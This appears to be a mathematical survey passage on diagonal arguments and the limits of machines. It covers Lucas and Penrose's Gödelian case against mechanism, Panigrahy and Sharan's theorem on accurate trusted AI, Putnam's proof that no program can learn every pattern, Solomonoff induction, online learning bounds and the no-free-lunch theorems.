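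The oracle is a consistent example, but it does not make the argument work. Its belief in its own soundness is one of its private reflections, whereas step 5 requires F to prove the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". That conditional is not a P-sentence, because "I am F" is a claim about everything people can prove. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern makes the more general point that if the principles about human provability apply only to arithmetic sentences, the mathematician can no longer infer the soundness of F′ from the soundness of F, or count the conditional as something that people have proved.

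Stern's reconstruction closely follows one that Shapiro published in 2003. Write K(A) for "people can in principle prove A". Penrose's steps then follow from Gödel's theorem and two principles:

- K(A) → A (people prove only truths);
- from a proof of A, infer K(A).

John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these two principles are inconsistent together, though each looks harmless. Take a sentence D with D ↔ ¬K(D). If K(D), then D is true by the first principle, and so ¬K(D). Hence ¬K(D), which gives D. This proves D, so K(D) by the second principle, which is a contradiction. Penrose's argument is therefore valid, but its premises are inconsistent, so one could also derive from them that the mind is a machine.

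### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a lecture of 1951. Let T be the set of true mathematical statements and K the set of those that an idealised human mind could prove. Idealised means free from error and from any limit on time or memory. Gödel's disjunction is that at least one of the following holds:

- no formal system F proves exactly the statements in K, so that the mind surpasses every machine;
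- some true statement of arithmetic is absolutely undecidable, meaning that neither it nor its negation is in K.

To prove the disjunction, suppose that the first alternative is false, so that K = F for some F. Everything in K is true, so F is sound. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement of arithmetic that F does not prove, and since K = F, the mind cannot prove it either. The mind also cannot prove the statement's negation, because the negation is false. So the second alternative holds.

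Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first half was true and the second false, but he did not claim to have proved either. He hoped a satisfactory treatment of paradoxes like the one about D would one day lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine.

He also thought each half counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be reduced to the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If some truths are absolutely undecidable, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator would know everything about what it created. The second inference is weak, because people can write programs whose behaviour they cannot work out.

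The disjunction applies only to the idealised mind. Actual people will prove only finitely many theorems, so by Boyer's point about Lucas, the first half is false for them and the second is trivially true. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, grants the idealisation for the sake of argument but points out how extreme it is. The idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of these contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

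Koellner examines what follows if one grants Lucas and Penrose everything they assume. He uses a formal system, EAT, that combines Peano arithmetic with axioms for truth and for K. Under the axioms for K, the mind knows all logical truths, draws the consequences of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows what it knows. The grammar of EAT prevents K from applying to code numbers, so the paradoxical sentence D can't be written in EAT. The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within EAT, which supports Gödel's description of the disjunction.

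### Knowing that one is a machine, but not which

Reinhardt also distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make. Number the formal systems F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on.

| Claim | In words | Status in EAT |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e (K = Fₑ) | The mind is equivalent to some machine | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | The mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine | Consistent (Carlson) |
| ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | There is a particular machine to which the mind knows that it is equivalent | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

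The last claim fails for the reason Gödel gave. A mind that knew it was equivalent to F₇, for example, would know that F₇ was sound, because it knows that its own theorems are true. It would then know that F₇ was consistent, which F₇ cannot prove. Timothy Carlson's result, published in 2000, covers the second-to-last row and is much harder to prove. It concerns a mind that is certain it is some machine but does not know which one.

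Mechanism is consistent with the axioms of EAT, so no argument from those axioms can refute it. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose overlooked the order of the symbols and mistook a good argument against ∃e K (K = Fₑ) for an argument against ∃e (K = Fₑ).

To turn one into the other, they would need the mind to recognise the consistency of every consistent system. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when he wrote, nobody knew whether it was. The 2026 proof of the hypothesis has settled that case, but not through any insight into the system. A mind that could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could decide every P-sentence, which no machine can do, so assuming such a mind means assuming that mechanism is false.

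The contradictory claim is also narrower than it may sound, because "know" here means "prove by the mind's own mathematical methods". Chalmers notes that people who studied their own brains would be using evidence from outside F, and that F could learn of its own consistency in that way without contradiction. Krajewski quotes Gödel making a similar remark to Hao Wang in 1972, that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and "even be empirically discoverable", though nobody could prove the equivalence.

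EAT avoids paradox by limiting what the mind can say about itself, and Penrose's second argument needs exactly what it forbids. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore built a more permissive system, DTK, in which claims about truth and provability can apply to sentences that themselves mention truth and provability. DTK marks some sentences as determinate, meaning that they are capable of being true or false. All of arithmetic is determinate, and paradoxical sentences are not. He proved that

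- DTK proves Gödel's disjunction;
- Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK;
- DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction.

The last result still holds under stronger principles about K, and Koellner gives reasons to doubt that any plausible change to the theory of truth would help. The result concerns the version of the disjunction that compares mind and machine only on arithmetic. The unrestricted version is itself indeterminate.

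Koellner found two illegitimate steps in Penrose's argument, each of which applies a rule to an indeterminate sentence. In *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend part of the argument by interpreting those sentences arithmetically. This makes the steps legitimate but weakens the conclusion, which becomes that any machine that matches the mind on arithmetic must miss some truth outside arithmetic that the mind can know. This does not establish what Penrose wanted, since a machine could still do all our mathematics.

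Stern found other theories of truth in which one can prove outright that the mind is not a machine, but the proof depends on the liar sentence L ("L is not true"). In these theories neither L nor its negation is true, so "L or not L" is not true either. Since the mind knows only truths, it does not know "L or not L". Every system with ordinary logic proves that sentence, so the mind differs from every such system. Stern finds this unconvincing because it relies on an oddity of the theories. It is also strange that the mind differs from a machine by failing to know a law of logic.

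Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, also argue that if a machine can prove arithmetical statements that the mind cannot know, the mind cannot know that the machine is consistent. Anyone who knows that a machine is consistent can check that it has proved a statement, infer that the statement is true, and thereby know it. This inference is safe only for P-sentences, because a consistent system can prove falsehoods of other kinds. (Peano arithmetic plus the axiom ¬Cons(PA) is an example.) The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, so people who accept Lean's logic and the checks on its unreadable proof can know that the hypothesis is true. The idealised mind can therefore know any P-sentence proved by a machine that it knows to be consistent.

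### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that people can go one better than a machine they trust. Their theorem concerns any AI system A that receives problems and either answers or says "don't know". It may toss coins. They define three properties, which in the paper's later version have the following names:

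- A is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on theory, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- A is a *human-level reasoning* system if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, A has some chance above zero of solving it.

*Theorem.* If A is accurate and trusted, it is not a human-level reasoning system.

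One of the problems they use is program verification, which here means deciding whether a program finishes on every input. In the simplest case, A uses no randomness and always answers or abstains in finite time. The difficult program, g, is a variant of the one in the halting problem. It runs A on g's own code to check whether g always finishes, then loops forever if A answers "yes" and stops otherwise.

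So a "yes" would be wrong. If A is accurate, it does not answer "yes", and g stops. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can therefore prove in a few lines that g always finishes, but A can never give that answer.

A more elaborate program covers systems that toss coins or sometimes run forever. It takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always finishes, the new program runs P on that same input and puts the word "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, the new program always finishes, because it runs P only after a correct verdict that P will finish. But if A could reach that verdict about the new program itself, then the new program, given its own code and the record of that run, would run itself on the same input over and over and never finish. An accurate A can therefore never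 give the right answer about the new program, however its coins fall.

With a deadline, as in the halting problem, the construction defeats only a system that answers quickly enough. Suppose the program asks A whether the program will still be running after T steps, stops if A answers "yes", and otherwise loops forever. An accurate A must say "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps, but people who trust A can prove the answer in a few lines, even if T is a trillion.

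Allowing some error does not remove it either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that need only be calibrated: if A answers "halts" on a fraction p of its runs, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They build a program that runs A on its own code many times, loops if A seems to answer "halts" more than half the time, and otherwise stops. Any p above zero is then wrong by more than 0.25. So if A is calibrated and always finishes, it must never answer "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

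### What trust contributes

Accuracy alone is enough to stop A from certifying g. Trust gives people the advantage over A. Without it, they can prove only the conditional

if A is accurate, then g always finishes.

A can prove this as well. It is the counterpart of Cons(F) → G in Lucas's argument, and people supply the missing premise, that A is accurate, by trusting A. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their theorem is more restricted than what Lucas and Penrose claimed, and that they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning. But their definition of human-level reasoning compares people who may use the premise "A is accurate" with a system that may not. The human proof is also only as good as the evidence for that premise. If people trust A because it passed a million tests, their belief that g finishes rests on those tests, which is weaker support than what mathematicians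 usually mean by a proof.

Giving A the same premise would not help. If A assumed that it was accurate and drew the obvious conclusion, it would answer "yes", g would loop, and A would no longer be accurate. A person can draw the conclusion safely only because g does not consult that person. If a program asked Alice whether it would finish and then did the opposite of what she predicted, she would be in the same position as Lucas faced with Whiteley's sentence. If she never predicts wrongly and always replies eventually, she must decline to predict, but friends who trust her can prove that the program will finish.

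The friends could also be AI systems. A second system, B, with A's accuracy among its axioms could certify g at once, but there would be another program that B could not certify. A and B cannot avoid this limit by certifying each other. If each accepted whatever the other proved, A could check that B certifies A, accept that result, and so certify itself. The theorem therefore limits any reasoner that certifies itself, and it applies to machines because they are reasoners. This matches what Chalmers found about belief.

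A system usually loses little by staying accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They extend the theorem to other kinds of behaviour, including whether a program ever does something harmful. For that case, the proof uses a program that runs A on itself and does harm only if A declares it harmless. An accurate A answers "don't know", so the program does no harm, and A has only failed to certify a harmless program. They also suggest that programs that call the system checking them may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general abilities. Developers might ask a model to check software that contains the same model. But the proof also requires the software to obtain the verdict on itself and do the opposite.

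## Putnam's proof that no program can learn every pattern

Hilary Putnam, who had found the missing premise in the Gödelian case against mechanism, used a diagonal argument of his own to show a limit on what a machine can learn. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to define how strongly a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963), Putnam argued that no such definition could be adequate. A definition that people could apply would amount to a program for prediction, because they could use it to calculate, from past observations, how probable each possible next observation was. As Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam told a radio audience that a machine following the correct definition would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine, and that no such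 machine can exist.

### The proof

Suppose that the observations form a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a rule that looks at the digits so far and gives a probability to each possible next digit. In a slightly simplified form, Putnam asked for two things:

- The predictor learns every computable pattern. If a program generates the sequence, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct next digit eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
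- The predictor is computable.

*Theorem.* No predictor meets both requirements.

*Proof.* Take any computable predictor and build a sequence one digit at a time. At each step, run the predictor on the digits so far, and choose a next digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a digit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. A program can carry out these instructions, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2.

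A simple victim is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for learning from frequencies. After n digits, of which k were 1s, it gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. If the construction breaks ties by choosing 0, it begins like this:

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
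| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |

The result is 010101..., a simple alternating pattern. Laplace's rule gives each 0 a probability of 1/2 and each 1 slightly less. Over the first thousand digits, its logarithmic loss is about 1,005 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for a predictor that always gives even odds. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to each digit of the alternating sequence has no loss.

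Laplace's rule fails here because it counts digits and ignores their order. An obvious repair is to keep separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The repaired rule soon learns to predict the alternating pattern, but Putnam's construction defeats it with another sequence, which starts with 0010 and then repeats 0110 forever.

Carnap replied to examples like these that his published methods ignored the order of observations. He said future methods would only need to learn "laws of finite span", in which the next digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. Both sequences above obey such laws. Putnam's own example, the hypothesis that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red, is not a law of this kind. Carnap thought that no physicist would take this hypothesis seriously, while Putnam thought that any good scientist could come to accept it.

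Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span avoids the theorem, because a single program can learn every such law, and the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against that program obeys none of them. But the restriction amounts to giving up the first requirement, since a method that cannot learn the pattern of the primes is not the cleverest possible.

The failure in Putnam's proof is also much worse than the single mistake that the simplest diagonal arguments guarantee. A predictor that has to commit itself to 0 or 1 can be wrong at every step. If it chooses at random, the construction can still hold it to about half marks. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which its expected number of errors after N digits is at least N/3, while another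 computable predictor makes none. (The figure is N/3 because Leshem's construction estimates the predictor's probabilities only roughly. Better estimates bring it as close to N/2 as one likes.)

### Whether scientists could do better

Putnam thought that scientists could manage the task because they invent theories, whereas Carnap's formulas went straight from past data to predictions. If Carnap were right, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". Putnam's alternative was a version of the hypothetico-deductive method. His version keeps a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed so far and predicts with the first one that fits all the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and somebody proposes it, this method will eventually select it and use it from then on.

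The difficulty is that somebody must propose the hypothesis. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the program and the method together are a computable predictor, so Putnam's proof applies to them. No program can generate a supply that includes every computable hypothesis. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, whom Sterkenburg quotes, asked why, if Putnam's method may consult such a source, Carnap's methods are "denied the same privilege". Sterkenburg shows that Carnap's methods could use it equally well, by spreading their initial probabilities over the same hypotheses. The theorem therefore applies equally to scientists and formulas, unless no program can reproduce human inventiveness. Lucas tried to prove that none can, but nothing in Putnam's argument supports that claim.

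### Solomonoff and Levin's way round the proof

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, proposed a system of prediction that was meant to be "at least as good as any other". Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. The system, now known as Solomonoff induction, is a mixture of other predictors. Let μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on be rules that each assign a probability to every finite string of digits x. Give each rule a starting weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and define

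ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

The mixture's probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. None of the terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) + log(1/w(i)).

The left-hand side is the mixture's total logarithmic loss on x, and the first term on the right is the loss of rule i. The mixture's regret against rule i is therefore at most log(1/w(i)), however long the sequence is and whatever produced it. With a thousand rules of equal weight, this bound is about 10 bits.

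If the mixture included every computable rule, it would learn every computable sequence, but by Putnam's theorem it could not be computable itself. Solomonoff noticed this too. The reason is that no program can list exactly the computable rules, just as no program can list exactly the programs that always finish.

Admitting programs that may run forever solved that earlier problem, and Solomonoff and Levin's approach does something similar. Feed a universal machine an endless series of coin tosses as its program, and let Q(x) be the chance that its output begins with x. A program of ℓ digits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so outputs that have short programs are more likely. Some programs print x and then get stuck, so Q(x0) + Q(x1) can be less than Q(x). Mathematicians call Q a semi-measure for this reason. It is also semi-computable, which means that a program can approach Q(x) from below,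 by running more and more programs for longer and longer. A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures. Q is one of them, and it dominates the rest: for each such ν there is a constant c above zero with Q(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every x. Q therefore learns every computable sequence, and it belongs to the class of rules that it competes with. (Hutter's AIXI uses a similar prior to choose actions, which raises problems of its own.)

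The diagonal argument returns when somebody asks for a prediction. The probability of a 1 after x is the ratio Q(x1)/Q(x), and as the estimates of the top and the bottom both rise, the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach these ratios from below:

1. Suppose that a program could. Start a sequence with 1, 1, 1 and so on. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so Q eventually learns it, and after some number of 1s it gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2.
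2. Search for such a point. The estimates only ever rise, so once an estimate passes 1/2, the true probability is certainly above 1/2. Put a 0 there.
3. Continue with 1s until the same thing happens again, put in another 0, and repeat forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, but Q gives more than even odds to the wrong digit infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption that Q learns every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

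Step 2 fails for Q's actual predictions, which are only limit-computable. An estimate may pass 1/2 and later sink below it, so there is no point at which the search can safely stop. This protects Q from the proof, but it also makes Q useless in practice, since nobody can tell when an estimate is good enough to use. Even among limit-computable predictors, none can learn every limit-computable sequence. Given an oracle for the halting problem, Putnam's original construction defeats any such predictor with a limit-computable sequence, and Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability.

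Some researchers therefore treat Q as an ideal for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives them much guidance. The definition of Q allows any universal machine, and for any computable predictor, one can choose a machine that makes the predictor count as an approximation of Q. Every such approximation also loses Q's ability to learn all computable sequences, which is what made Q attractive.

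An approximation can still be good on average while making large errors on particular patterns. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes a result by Li and Teng about predictors whose average loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. On a pattern whose shortest program has K digits, such a predictor's accumulated error can be of order η·2^K, and this happens on infinitely many patterns. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, the error is about a million, so the average gives no useful assurance about that pattern. The ideal mixture gives such a pattern so little weight that an approximation can get it wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

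### How complex the predictor has to be

If no program can learn every pattern, one might settle for all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out what this would require. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered predictors that answer 0 or 1, and counted a sequence as learned if every prediction is correct from some point on. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of its shortest program. (The results below hold up to a constant that depends only on the programming language.)

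A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. But every predictor also gets every prediction wrong on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself. The program for that sequence runs the predictor and reverses each answer.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself. The predictor does not learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must be more complex than n, and the predictor is at least as complex as the sequence.

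Legg also showed that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. Let h be the number of programs of length up to n that print digits forever, and suppose h is built into the predictor. After seeing k digits, the predictor runs all programs of length up to n until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then finds one whose output matches the digits seen so far and predicts that program's next digit. Once k is large enough, those h programs are exactly the ones that print forever, and any that match the digits seen will continue the sequence correctly. Writing down h takes roughly n + 2 log₂ n digits, which is about 1,020 for n = 1,000. No program can compute h for every n, so someone would have to supply it.

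These bounds are less restrictive than they sound, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from a certain point on, produces the nth digit within 2ⁿ steps. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that agrees with the data to predict the next digit. By this standard, a simple program can learn any pattern that a physical process is ever likely to compute.

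That predictor is useless in practice, since after only 100 digits it would need about 10⁶¹ steps. A good cipher quickly produces digits that no known efficient method can predict, and Legg's predictor would learn them only by trying every key. Ciphers do not work by diagonalization, however. Generating a sequence by Putnam's method requires doing all the predictor's computing and then reversing the answer. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for running time, since reversing a digit takes almost no time. As with the halting problem, the adversary therefore needs slightly more time than the predictor it defeats.

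Legg also showed that for any consistent formal system there is a number m such that, for n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular program that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs until it found one, and then print the predictor. This search program would need only about log₂ n digits plus a fixed amount, which for large n contradicts the fact that the predictor has a complexity of at least n. Legg estimated m at around 1,000 and inferred that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The theorem concerns proofs that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to the limit, including those that are impossibly slow to compute. It does not rule out proofs of other useful guarantees.

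### Doing nearly as well as the best of a thousand rivals

The theory of online learning offers such guarantees, even when an adversary chooses the sequence. Its aim is to do nearly as well as the best of N given rivals, whichever of them that turns out to be. The best-known method is called Hedge, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook by Elad Hazan, sets it out. In the case of predicting digits it works as follows:

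1. Give each rival a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a rival at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and copy its prediction.
3. When the correct digit appears, multiply the weight of every rival that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. Then go back to step 2.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved that over T rounds, with a suitable η, the learner's expected number of errors exceeds that of the best rival by at most

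√(T ln N / 2),

a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states along with the right choice, η = √(8 ln N / T). With 1,000 rivals and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so each mistake costs a rival about 7% of its weight. The learner can then expect at most 186 more errors than the best rival, which is under 2% of the rounds.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner has a probability ℓ of being wrong in some round, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) implies that the round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Let L be the learner's expected number of errors over all T rounds. The final total is then at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But a rival that made L* errors still has a weight of e^(−ηL*), and the total cannot be smaller than that. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

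L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the stated η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

This proof holds wherever the digits come from. The adversary may know the method, the weights and all the earlier random choices, but it must not know the current random choice in advance. The method needs that protection. Suppose the adversary can decide separately in each round which rivals suffer a loss. Aleksandrs Slivkins explains in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that it can then make any deterministic learner lose every time, by penalising only the rival the learner is about to follow. Over T rounds with N rivals, at least one rival suffers at most T/N losses. In the example above, the learner would lose 10,000 times and the best rival at most 10 times.

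Some regret remains even when the learner uses randomness. If the digits are tosses of a fair coin, every learner is wrong half the time on average. But if one rival always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, the luckier of the two makes on average about 40 fewer errors than the learner over 10,000 tosses. Regret therefore has to grow at least in proportion to √T, but it shrinks towards zero as a share of all rounds.

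### Why the guarantee does not contradict Putnam

Hedge makes random choices, but the probabilities it uses are computable, so Putnam's construction works against it. Suppose that an adversary runs the construction for 10,000 rounds against a learner with 1,000 rivals. In each round the adversary picks a digit to which the learner gives a probability of at most 1/2, so its expected number of errors is at least 5,000. Hedge's guarantee still holds, and it implies that every rival makes at least 4,814 errors, so none does much better than random guessing.

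A predictor that calculates the learner's weights and gives the answer they make less likely gets every digit right. It is not among the 1,000 rivals, and Hedge's guarantee covers only those rivals. Adding it to the list would raise the bound by only slightly more than a hundredth of an error. But the learner with 1,001 rivals is a new predictor, and the construction builds a new sequence against it. Lucas's opponents faced the same problem when they added a Gödel sentence to a machine.

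Putnam compared a predictor with every computable rival, including those that somebody designs after seeing its program, whereas the regret bound compares it only with a list of rivals drawn up beforehand. A predictor can have low regret and still predict terribly if all the rivals on the list are terrible, so choosing the list involves an assumption about the world. The no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all problems, support a related point.

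If one of the rivals is perfect, even a deterministic learner can limit its errors by following the majority of the rivals that have not yet made a mistake. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of those rivals are eliminated, so with 1,000 rivals the learner makes at most 9 errors. An adversary can contradict the learner 9 times, but then only one rival is left, and contradicting that one would violate the assumption that some rival is perfect. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) studies which infinite classes of patterns a program can learn with a finite number of mistakes.

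The list of rivals can also be infinite, provided that a program can generate it. Leshem uses all the primitive recursive predictors, the ones limited to loops of preset length. A master program weighs their predictions much as Hedge does, and brings in rival number e at round e(e + 1)/2, so that it only ever has to run finitely many of them. On every sequence of N digits, its expected errors exceed those of rival e by at most

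e(e + 1)/2 + √N·[ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43].

For rival number 10 and a million digits, this is about 5,365 errors, or roughly half a percent. The master is computable, but it cannot be primitive recursive. If it were, the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it would be primitive recursive too, and one of its rivals would predict that sequence perfectly. In this case the diagonal argument forces the master to lie outside the primitive recursive class but does not prevent it from competing with the whole class.

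The master can even do better than every predictor on its list. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while the master's error rate falls to zero if its list is in a suitable order. The list includes tables that each hold the correct digits up to some point and are useless afterwards, and the master switches to longer tables in time.

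Leshem observes that a trained language model with fixed weights and a limit on its running time is a primitive recursive predictor, so the master will eventually do about as well as any such model. But the wait may be very long, because the guarantee against rival e only starts after about e²/2 rounds. In a list that orders programs by length, a program of a billion binary digits has a position number hundreds of millions of digits long. Someone who already has the model can avoid the wait by putting it first in the list.

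## The no-free-lunch theorems

In Putnam's proof, an adversary targets one particular predictor. In the 1990s David Wolpert removed the adversary and found that, averaged over every problem they might face, all learners do equally well, and no better than random guessing. This result and others like it are called no-free-lunch theorems. The result depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, so the theorems do not prove on their own that no general-purpose learning algorithm can exist, though people often cite them as proof of this.

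### Three inputs and eight labellings

Suppose that there are N possible inputs and that each has a correct label, 0 or 1. A labelling f fixes the correct label of every input, so there are 2^N labellings. A learner A sees the labels of some inputs, its training data, and guesses the rest. Let L(A, f) be the fraction of the unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general theorem whose simplest case is that, for every learner A,

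(1/2^N) Σ_f L(A, f) = 1/2.

The sum runs over all 2^N labellings and counts each of them once, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin decided every label.

With three inputs a, b and c there are eight labellings. Suppose a learner sees the labels of a and b and guesses the label of c. The table compares a learner that guesses the same label as b with one that guesses the opposite label.

| Labels of a and b | Label of c | Repeating b | Reversing b |
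|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight. There are 16 deterministic learners, because a learner makes one of two guesses for each of the four pairs it might see. All 16 are right four times, because two labellings remain possible whichever pair the learner sees, and its guess fits exactly one of them. Random guessing is also right half the time on average. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Whatever the training data, half of the labellings that fit them label any given unseen input 0 and half label it 1.

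One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each method on it and keeps the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Both procedures turn data into guesses, so both count as learners, and they have the same average performance.

### The theorem for search

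Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about search in 1997. An optimiser looks for the highest value of a function f, which assigns a value from a finite set Y to each point of a finite set X. At each step it evaluates f at a new point, and it may use the values found so far to decide where to look next. Take any deterministic optimiser and any list of m values. The number of functions on which the optimiser finds exactly those values, in that order, is

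|Y|^(|X| − m),

because the list fixes f at the m points that the optimiser visits and leaves it free everywhere else. This number is the same for every optimiser. So if all functions are equally likely, every optimiser has the same chance of finding any given list of values, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) puts it in the language of probability. An optimiser that always moves uphill takes as long on average to reach the highest point as one that always moves downhill.

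The theorems also hold for some non-uniform averages. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint's exact condition. Optimisers are equal on average by every measure of performance if and only if shuffling a function's values among its points never changes the function's probability.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that he ever advocated a uniform distribution, which he regards as a tool for proving other things. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, an algorithm's expected performance is

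Σ_f P(f) × (its performance on f).

The world determines the first factor and the algorithm determines the second, so success depends on how well the two factors match. An optimiser that beats random search on some functions must lose to it on the others by the same total amount.

### Averages and diagonal arguments

A diagonal construction works against these learners too. After a deterministic learner has seen its training data and guessed a label for every unseen input, we can assign each of those inputs the opposite label. The resulting labelling fits the training data, but the learner is wrong on every unseen input.

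The diagonal argument concerns only the labelling on which the learner does worst, whereas the averaging theorem shows that failures and successes balance across all labellings that fit the training data. With 20 unseen inputs, there are 1,048,576 such labellings. The learner is wrong on all 20 inputs under exactly one labelling, right on all 20 under exactly one other, and makes exactly ten mistakes under 184,756 of them.

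Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example that combines the two. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Each rule is wrong on all three days in exactly one history, the one Putnam's construction would produce, and right on all three days in exactly one other, which the construction would produce if it agreed with each prediction instead of contradicting it.

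Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results like Putnam's absolute because they do not depend on assigning probabilities to problems. These results can even conflict with the idea that all learners are equal. Suppose that a method succeeds on an infinite sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. If a method T fails on a sequence s, a new method can predict s for as long as the data match it, and switch to T at the first mismatch. The new method succeeds on s and on every sequence where T succeeds, so by this standard it is strictly better than T. It makes extra mistakes on sequences that begin like s, but only finitely many on each, and the standard ignores these, while Wolpert's average counts every mistake.

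### A worst case for every learner

The version in most textbooks is a worst-case theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider a learner that receives m randomly drawn examples, where there are at least 2m possible inputs. For every such learner there is a labelling, and a way of drawing the inputs, such that

- some classifier makes no errors at all;
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error rate is at least 1/8.

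The proof uses Wolpert's average to show that a bad case exists. It takes 2m inputs, each equally likely to be drawn, so the learner's m training examples cover at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong half the time on the inputs it hasn't seen, so its average error rate is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give it an expected error rate of at least 1/4. Let p be the probability that its error rate on that labelling is at least 1/8. Since the error rate is never above 1, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7.

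Reversing the learner's guesses would not prove this, because they depend on which examples the learner happens to draw. A labelling that contradicts its guesses after one draw may match its guesses after another.

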